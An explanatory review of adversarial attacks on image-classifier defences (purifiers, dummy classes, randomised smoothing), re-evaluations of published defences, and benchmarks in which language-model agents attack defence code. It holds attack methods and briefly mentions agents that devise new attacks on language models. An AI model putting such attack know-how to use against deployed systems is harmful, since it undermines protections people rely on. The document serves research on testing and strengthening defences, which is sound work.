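A query attacker doesn't have the system's weights but can send it images and see its answers. A transfer attacker makes adversarial examples against another system that they control and hopes these also fool the target.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences against attackers who build their own stand-in. They left out attacks that rely on queries alone, because a little random noise in the defence can be enough to disrupt those. Their weaker attacker trains a stand-in on the defence's training data with the original labels. The stronger one also queries the defence:

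1. Send the training pictures to the defended system and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a small network to give the same labels.
3. Shift each picture slightly in a direction that affects the small network's answer, and add the shifted copies to the collection.
4. Get labels for the new pictures from the defended system and train again.

For CIFAR-10, the collection starts at 50,000 images and doubles after each round, so the fourth round uses labels for 400,000. The attacker then runs PGD, C&W and four other white-box attacks on the small network and submits the resulting images to the defence.

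k-winners-take-all did about as well as an undefended network against this attacker, or slightly worse, in almost every test. Xiao and colleagues had found a large benefit in their own transfer test. Mahmood and colleagues attribute its slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 to lower clean accuracy, caused by a difference between two software libraries. They also explain why they would not expect k-WTA to help. The new activation function hardly changes how the network labels clean pictures, so an attacker who imitates those labels can ignore it. The jumps that spoil k-WTA's gradient don't matter either, because the attacker computes gradients on a smooth copy.

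ComDefend, an autoencoder purifier, did little better. It compresses each pixel from 24 bits to 12, adds noise and rebuilds the image. It performed about as well as no defence on CIFAR-10, but improved accuracy under attack by an average of 8.84 points on Fashion-MNIST.

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points. Buffer Zones had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, 66.7 points against one of the attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. It runs several classifiers (eight in its largest version), each with its own secret image transformation, and rejects any image on which they disagree. Rejection also leaves the attacker without a label to learn from.

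### What a secret purifier hides

An attacker may suspect that there is a purifier without knowing which one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave this attacker the target's classifier (an ordinary ResNet-50) and a short diffusion purifier as a stand-in for the unknown one. The attacker ran 40 steps of PGD through both, with a budget of 4/255, averaging five gradients per step. Wang and colleagues then passed the resulting images through eight other purifiers, without any queries or further changes.

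The table gives the share of pictures that the target system mislabelled. In the last column, the attacker's stand-in was a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood.

| Target's purifier | Attack ignores the purifier | Diffusion stand-in | Mean-filter stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
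| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| Noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% (same purifier) |

When the attacker used a diffusion purifier as a stand-in, the average success rate over the eight purifiers rose from 16% to 79%. The 80.4% in the paper's abstract also counts the classifier without a purifier. DiffPure led to wrong labels for 4.8% of the same pictures without any attack, so some of these errors would have happened anyway. An attack that ignored DiffPure therefore achieved almost nothing, while one that only guessed that the purifier used diffusion succeeded on most pictures.

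Wang and colleagues attribute this to image regions that different purifiers leave sensitive. They added random changes of 16/255 to every pixel value, purified the results and sorted the locations into three groups. The output hardly moves at purified locations, and at smooth ones it moves in the same direction whatever the sign of the change. The remaining locations are sensitive, and an attacker can still use them. The resulting maps were positively correlated for every pair of purifiers.

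The maps are weaker evidence than the attacks. Wang and colleagues score smooth locations as −1, purified ones as 0 and sensitive ones as +1, then compare maps by cosine similarity. If two purifiers each independently made 80% of locations smooth and 20% sensitive, their similarity would still be 0.36. A positive score can therefore come from both purifiers smoothing most of the picture, even if their sensitive locations are unrelated, a problem the transfer results don't have.

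Keeping the choice of purifier secret thus gives little protection if the attacker has the classifier. An attacker can use one published diffusion purifier as a good enough substitute for another, so replacing a purifier after its design leaks, or choosing one at random for each image, won't help much. Random choice had already failed with MagNet's autoencoders.

Keeping the classifier secret may protect a system more than keeping the purifier secret. Every system in the purifier test used the same ResNet-50, which the attacker had. When Wang and colleagues transferred ordinary PGD examples from a ResNet-50 to three networks of other designs, only 2.8% succeeded at 4/255, and the best of seven transfer attacks reached 14.3%. They did not test purifiers in front of different classifiers, so it is unknown how much more protection comes from keeping both secret. An attacker with training data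 and many queries could build a copy of the classifier, as in Mahmood and colleagues' study.

### When a limited attacker is a fair assumption

It is fair to assume an unaware attacker when the attacker must finalise the altered picture before the purifier is chosen and can't revise it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues mainly study one such case. Some artists and photographers add small changes to their pictures before publishing them, so that image-editing models produce poor results. The artist is in the attacker's position here, and someone who wants to edit the picture without permission can choose any purifier after publication. The purifier EditorClean largely defeated all six protection methods in the study. For one of them, AdvPaint, it raised the similarity between edits of the protected picture and edits of the original from 13.8 to 19.4 decibels. Unprotected pictures scored 19.6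 after purification.

Most public image classifiers, however, let attackers see the result and try again. An attacker whose examples work on the downloaded classifier but fail on the live system has a strong hint that something is cleaning the input. In Wang and colleagues' test, acting on that hint would have raised the success rate against DiffPure from 6.0% to 63.6%. It is therefore a poor assumption that attackers of such systems are unaware of the purification.

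Assuming a limit on queries is easier to justify, because the operator can enforce it. An attacker would find it hard to build a stand-in model from 400,000 labels unnoticed if the service charges for each query or restricts accounts. But a query limit does nothing against an attacker who already has a good stand-in, and it fails if the product runs on a device the attacker can buy.

Collaert and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness should no longer be the main benchmark and that researchers should focus on more realistic attackers. They are right that an operator may care most about attackers who know little. Their table is also a good reason to publish both figures, because a reader who saw only the 92.23% would not know that one better-informed attacker would break the system almost completely. They concede that adversarial training is still better against an attacker with full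 access.

### Randomised smoothing

A proof avoids the question of what the attacker knows. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which labels a picture by majority vote over noisy copies. Each copy has independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on every value:

g(x) = the label c for which P[ f(x + noise) = c ] is highest

Let pA be the probability of the winning label and pB that of the runner-up. No change with an l2 length below

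R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

can alter the label that g gives. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the guarantee to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

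The formula follows from how much two clouds of noise overlap. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but keeps its shape. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with f giving the winning label on one side only. That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the picture, and the change brings it r/σ closer. The winner's probability can therefore fall no lower than

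Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise no higher than Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ ). In the example, a change of length 0.2 leaves the winner with at least 68% of the votes and the runner-up with at most 32%. At 0.32, both bounds reach 50%, and the guarantee ends.

The argument depends only on how often f gives each label, so it holds even if f rounds its input, masks its gradients or contains a long loop, and even if the attacker knows every weight. The noise has to be fresh, because an attacker who knew the exact draws could target those instead of the average.

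Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the system estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify many more copies with new noise and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate a value that pA exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence.
4. If that value is above 0.5, use it for pA, set pB to 1 − pA and report the radius. Otherwise, give no guarantee for this picture.

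Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a guarantee that holds to at least that radius. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius, apart from a small chance of error in the estimates.

### A purifier inside the proof

Ordinary classifiers do badly on pictures with this much noise, so pA is low and the radius small or zero. One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy pictures. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier:

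f(x + noise) = classifier( denoise(x + noise) )

The theorem covers any f, so it also covers this combination. If the denoiser is poor, pA falls and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee stays valid. This is a great advantage over the purifiers in earlier sections, whose faults could go unnoticed until someone found the right attack.

In 2022, Carlini and other researchers used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. It needs no retraining, because removing normally distributed noise is what a diffusion model learns to do. The developer only has to find the step at which the model expects the right amount of noise. Diffusion models scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles σ, so the condition is

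√( (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ ) = 2σ

For σ = 0.25 this gives ᾱₜ = 0.8, which the common 1,000-step schedule reaches at about step 145. The system adds the noise, multiplies the result by √ᾱₜ and estimates the clean image in a single pass through the network. Other researchers use several passes, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that this improves classification while keeping the same guarantee.

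DiffPure is close to this design because, after adding noise, it works only from the noisy image. A majority vote over many DiffPure runs is therefore a smoothed classifier, and the theorem applies to it. At step 100, the noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. If 99% of the runs give the right label, the radius is about 0.4. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 1.8/255 then cannot change the vote's result. The attacks that defeated DiffPure used changes of up to 8/255, so they don't contradict the proof.

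For the proof to hold, the noise must be added before any purification, and the denoiser must receive only the noisy picture. If a purifier cleans the picture before the noise is added, the radius applies to the purified picture, and the purifier may have turned a small change into a larger one. Guided purifiers such as GDMP and MimicDiffusion fail the second condition because they use the original picture to guide denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* tries to allow some guidance without losing the proof. It accounts for what the guidance reveals using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much an output can depend on its input.

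*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that diffusion models make errors in estimating the noise to be removed, so the classifier receives images that differ systematically from those in its training. The paper proposes training the classifier to withstand these errors, and claims the best certified accuracy so far against l2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

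### How much the radius covers

A radius of 0.32 is useful against an attacker with an l2 budget. For instance, it covers any change of up to 0.32 to a single value, almost a third of the full range. But it covers very little against an l∞ attacker. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change by the same amount, each can change by only 0.32/√3,072, or about 1.5/255. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the limit is about 0.2/255 each.

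The radius would have to be 1.74 to cover every l∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows what this requires at different noise levels, taking pB as 1 − pA.

| Noise σ | Radius if pA = 0.9 | Radius if pA = 0.99 | pA needed for a radius of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.58 | All but about 2 in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 99.975% |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 95.9% |

With σ = 0.25, no practical number of samples could establish such a probability. With σ = 1, the required probability looks modest, but the noise is as large as the whole range from black to full brightness and leaves little to recognise in a 32 × 32 picture. More noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, from July 2025, says that smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks and that it reduces ordinary accuracy.

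The number of copies limits the radius too. If every noisy copy gets the same label, σ is 0.25 and the developer wants 99.9% confidence, the system can certify a radius of at most 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. Each copy needs at least one pass through the diffusion model and one through the classifier. Kassis and colleagues' timings for DiffPure suggest about 2 milliseconds per pass when a graphics card processes many copies together. At that speed, 100,000 copies of one small CIFAR-10 picture would take about three and a half minutes. A developer can spend that long on each picture to certify a test set once and use far fewer copies in service, but each live answer then comes with a smaller radius or none.

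The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to any single run. With pA = 0.9, one pass through the denoiser and classifier gives a wrong label 10% of the time, even on an unaltered picture. The certified accuracy of the smoothed system therefore doesn't apply to a product that purifies each picture only once to save time.

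## How often published defences have failed, and why

Proofs cover only small changes to the input, so most claims made for purifiers and sparse networks still rest on the failure of the attacks tried against them. Every few years, researchers have re-attacked a batch of published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

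### Five re-evaluations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined detectors, which try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined defences accepted at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a wide collection of models, and Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined defences that adjust the input or the network for each image.

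| Study | Defences | How chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | Recent proposals for detectors | All 10 bypassed |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | ICLR 2018 papers claiming white-box robustness without a proof | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 without randomness | Models from papers at leading conferences | 48 below the reported accuracy, 13 of them by more than 10 points |
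| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Papers at three leading conferences, one for each idea | All 13 weakened, most to the level of a baseline model |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | Recent defences that adapt at test time | None clearly better than an ordinary fixed defence |

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and broke seven. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues, however, say the study broke eight. The 2022 group of defences included Shi and colleagues' purifier, which lost almost all its accuracy.

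Testing improved greatly over these years. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The developers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study had also released their code or supplied it on request. The study still broke all thirteen, so by then the main problem was that papers used poor adaptive attacks, rather than none at all.

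### Not a random sample

The failure rate in the table ranges from 13 in 49 to 13 in 13, depending on how the researchers chose their targets, how hard they attacked and what they counted as a failure. Neither figure is a good estimate for defences in general. Croce and Hein, who found 13 in 49, used the same four attacks on every model. Those attacks miss some weaknesses, so at least 13 results were badly overstated. Their collection also included adversarially trained networks, which tend to withstand attack and so lower the failure rate.

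Tramèr and colleagues took more care over selection than most. They published the results for every defence they had picked, whether or not the attack was interesting. But they wanted each defence to illustrate a distinct idea and took only one when two papers shared an idea, so their thirteen defences are better read as a sample of ideas than of papers. This rule probably favoured defences that would fail, because a new mechanism is more likely to interfere with gradients than another variant of adversarial training is.

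The true failure rate is hard to estimate because some results are never published. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, which is why attack papers cover eight or ten at once. Someone who spends a month failing to break a defence has even less to publish. The thirty-odd broken defences are also only about 1% of the 3,000 papers that Croce and colleagues counted in 2021, and most of the others have probably never faced an independent adaptive attack.

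"Broken" defences also differ widely in how much robustness they retain. Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to show that each original test had overstated the accuracy, not to reduce it to 0%. They found that most of the thirteen defences did not add even partial robustness, but they explicitly do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. DiffPure lost more than 20 points when others retested it, but it is still far more accurate under attack than an undefended classifier. A developer who wants to use an idea from a broken defence should therefore look up its accuracy in the retest and compare that with the accuracy of the same classifier without the defence.

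### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In a more recent case, both sides made mistakes. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented at a 2024 workshop, describes a defence that gives the network noisy versions of the picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from the inner layers and the last layer into a single label. They had observed that a change made to fool the whole network often leaves the inner layers' predictions correct, so these could outweigh the last layer's wrong prediction.

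The defence withstood several strong standard attacks, and its gradients looked meaningful to people. When an attacker tried to push a picture towards a chosen class, the added noise resembled that class. Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually produce noise that looks like nothing in particular, so this suggested that the network had learned something closer to what people use to recognise objects.

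Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They attributed most of its apparent strength to gradient masking, caused by the random noise and the way it combines predictions. Using standard adaptive attack techniques and an l∞ budget of 8/255, they reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A defence can evidently have gradients that look meaningful and still provide very little robustness.

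Those are the corrected figures. The attackers' first report overstated the damage because a bug in their code let the changes exceed the budget. They reported changes of up to ten times the budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported up to twenty times, or 160/255.

Either excess makes the first figures useless as evidence about a budget of 8/255. Ten times that budget is about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, enough to make most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, and at twenty times no defence can beat guessing. The testers could have caught the bug by measuring the largest change in the saved pictures with separate code, since a check inside the attack may contain the same mistake.

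Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the attack respects the budget. He is right in a narrow sense, because the corrected figure is 11% and an undefended network would be at or near 0%. But 11% is a quarter of what the 2017 adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack. The attackers were right that the defence had been greatly overestimated, though their first numbers did not support that claim.

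### Dummy classes and the wrong target

A defence can defeat a standard test without gradient masking. In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues retested a defence called DUCAT in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. DUCAT adds a "dummy" partner for every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. The network learns to label a clean picture of a cat "cat" and an altered one "dummy cat". In use, the system translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers count as correct. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures partly because it requires a network to treat clean and altered pictures alike, and DUCAT relaxes that requirement.

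Suppose a picture of a cat gets a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", the highest of the other classes. An attack raises "dummy cat" to 6, lowers "cat" to 2.5 and leaves "dog" at 2. By the usual measure, the true score minus the best other score, the attack has gone from 2 to −3.5 and has succeeded. But the system still answers "cat". The measure that matters is

max(cat, dummy cat) − best score of any other class

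and this has risen from 3 to 4. The attacker has moved further from a real error while the loss reported steady progress. In the terms that Tramèr and colleagues use, the loss is not consistent.

Yu and colleagues' attack pushes against both outputs at once. If z is the score for the true class and d the score for its dummy, the attack gives weight

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z − d)))

to the loss for the true class and 1 − α to the loss for the dummy. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of their tests, the attacked cat above has α of about 0.001, so nearly all the effort goes into lowering "dummy cat". When the two scores are equal, each gets half.

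A simpler fix would be to keep only the larger score in each pair and run an ordinary attack on the ten that remain. Yu and colleagues argue against handling only one of the two outputs at a time, and their own attack became weaker when they set c so high that the weight switched abruptly from one output to the other.

They combined dummy classes with three forms of adversarial training and used a budget of 8/255 throughout:

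| Dataset | Adversarial training used | Clean | AutoAttack | New attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

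On CIFAR-10, the two versions with the highest clean accuracy were also the most overestimated. They seemed to gain robustness with much less than the usual loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training, but most of that advantage came from how they were tested. All three CIFAR-10 results are below the 2017 network's 44.04%, although that network was larger. The exact values are slightly uncertain because an overview chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first row instead of 58.61% and 29.52%, but a difference of two or three points does not affect the conclusion.

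The new attack needed very little computation. It was more effective against the first defence in the table after three steps than AutoAttack was after 4,900.

### Why the first figure is usually too high

The best-documented cause is that developers reuse old attacks without adapting them, as many did for the thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers contribute to the problem, because they usually present the final successful attack and leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning behind it. Developers can copy such an attack but can't learn from it how to design the next one. Running AutoAttack on a network with dummy classes is the same mistake, even though AutoAttack is a more respected tool.

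Long computing times partly explain why some designs are poorly tested. An exact-gradient attack on a diffusion purifier can take many minutes per picture, so testers are tempted to use fewer steps, gradients that are faster to compute, or only a few hundred pictures. Computing time explains much less about the poor testing of other designs. Fairly simple attacks broke the thirteen defences, and the attack on dummy classes took a fraction of AutoAttack's steps. For most designs, a better test would have required more thought from the developers but little extra hardware.

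Faulty code is common in both attacks and defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets among the causes of unreliable tests. Sabre's reversed gradient raised the measured accuracy, while the oversized changes in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere lowered it. Both errors favoured what the testers hoped to show, and people look less hard for bugs when they like the result.

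The effect of rewarding high numbers is harder to document, because nobody has measured how it changes the way developers test. But it can inflate published figures even if everyone is honest. If ten groups each had a new defence with a true robust accuracy of 45%, and their attacks varied in quality, the measured figures might range from 45% to 63%. Reviewers and readers would pay most attention to the 63%, which came from the group with the weakest attack. A claim to beat all earlier defences therefore deserves more suspicion than a modest one, unless the test behind it was better.

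These causes reinforce one another. An unsuitable attack or a bug produces a high robustness figure, which makes the paper easier to publish, and outsiders get little credit for correcting it. Of the four causes, unsuitable attacks seem to explain the most cases, but the reward for high figures probably does more to explain why the errors last.

### Letting language models attack defences

Outsiders may have little reason to check defences one by one, but software might do it for them. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether agents, language models that can write and run code, can do this checking. An agent receives a defence's code, optionally the paper describing it, and 1,000 pictures to alter within a stated limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its clean accuracy.

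The benchmark's research defences come from a pool of 612,495 papers, which were filtered down to 211 that described distinct defences and came with code. Only 46 of the 211 ran after a few hours of work on each. Most of the others depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. The benchmark also has 24 exercise-style defences from a course on testing robustness, which use ideas from the research literature but have short, clean code.

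Carlini and colleagues split the attack into four tasks. The agent first gets the defence to run on a picture, then makes it differentiable, then takes one gradient-sign step and finally runs an attack with many steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on research code in the first version of the benchmark, completed these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. It failed at the first task on 20 defences, before any attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.

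When an agent did reach a masked gradient, it never repaired it correctly. In one case it replaced the gradient of a difficult operation with one that returned the sum of the input pixels. Agents did little better when the model's instructions included a paper that had already broken the defence.

The scores rose within months. In the version published at a conference in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report these results:

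| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 was hardly better than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but broke more than twice as many research defences, so skill on tidy code poorly predicts skill on real code. The benchmark's public page of logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. Language models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the 37% is probably well below what current models could achieve.

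Even a perfect attacker would score below 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks, and one that truly keeps more than half its clean accuracy under attack would count as unbroken. An agent would also usually get no credit for showing that a defence's claimed 70% accuracy under attack was really 50%, although that correction could change which defence a developer chooses. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a success as a definitive break, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

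The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees, and a full run over all 75 defences took between 24 and 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card. A conference could therefore afford to have agents attack every submitted defence, and repeat the attacks each time a better model appeared. This would remove much of the selection in the present record, because nobody would have to decide which defences were interesting enough to attack. It would also fill in missing results, including failed attacks. Developers could run the same agents on their own defences before publishing.

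Agents may eventually invent techniques as well as apply known ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that, without human help, designed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Image defences are a different problem, but getting around masked gradients requires the same kind of invention.

Automatic attacks would need a separate program to check the budget and score the images on the original defence, since an agent can make the same error as the people who attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere. There is also a risk that "no agent broke it" will be treated as evidence of robustness, as passing AutoAttack was for dummy classes. Agents can only attack defences that run, and 165 of 211 were unusable after a few hours' effort. Developers can help later testers most by releasing trained weights, fixed library versions and a script that reproduces the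 clean accuracy.
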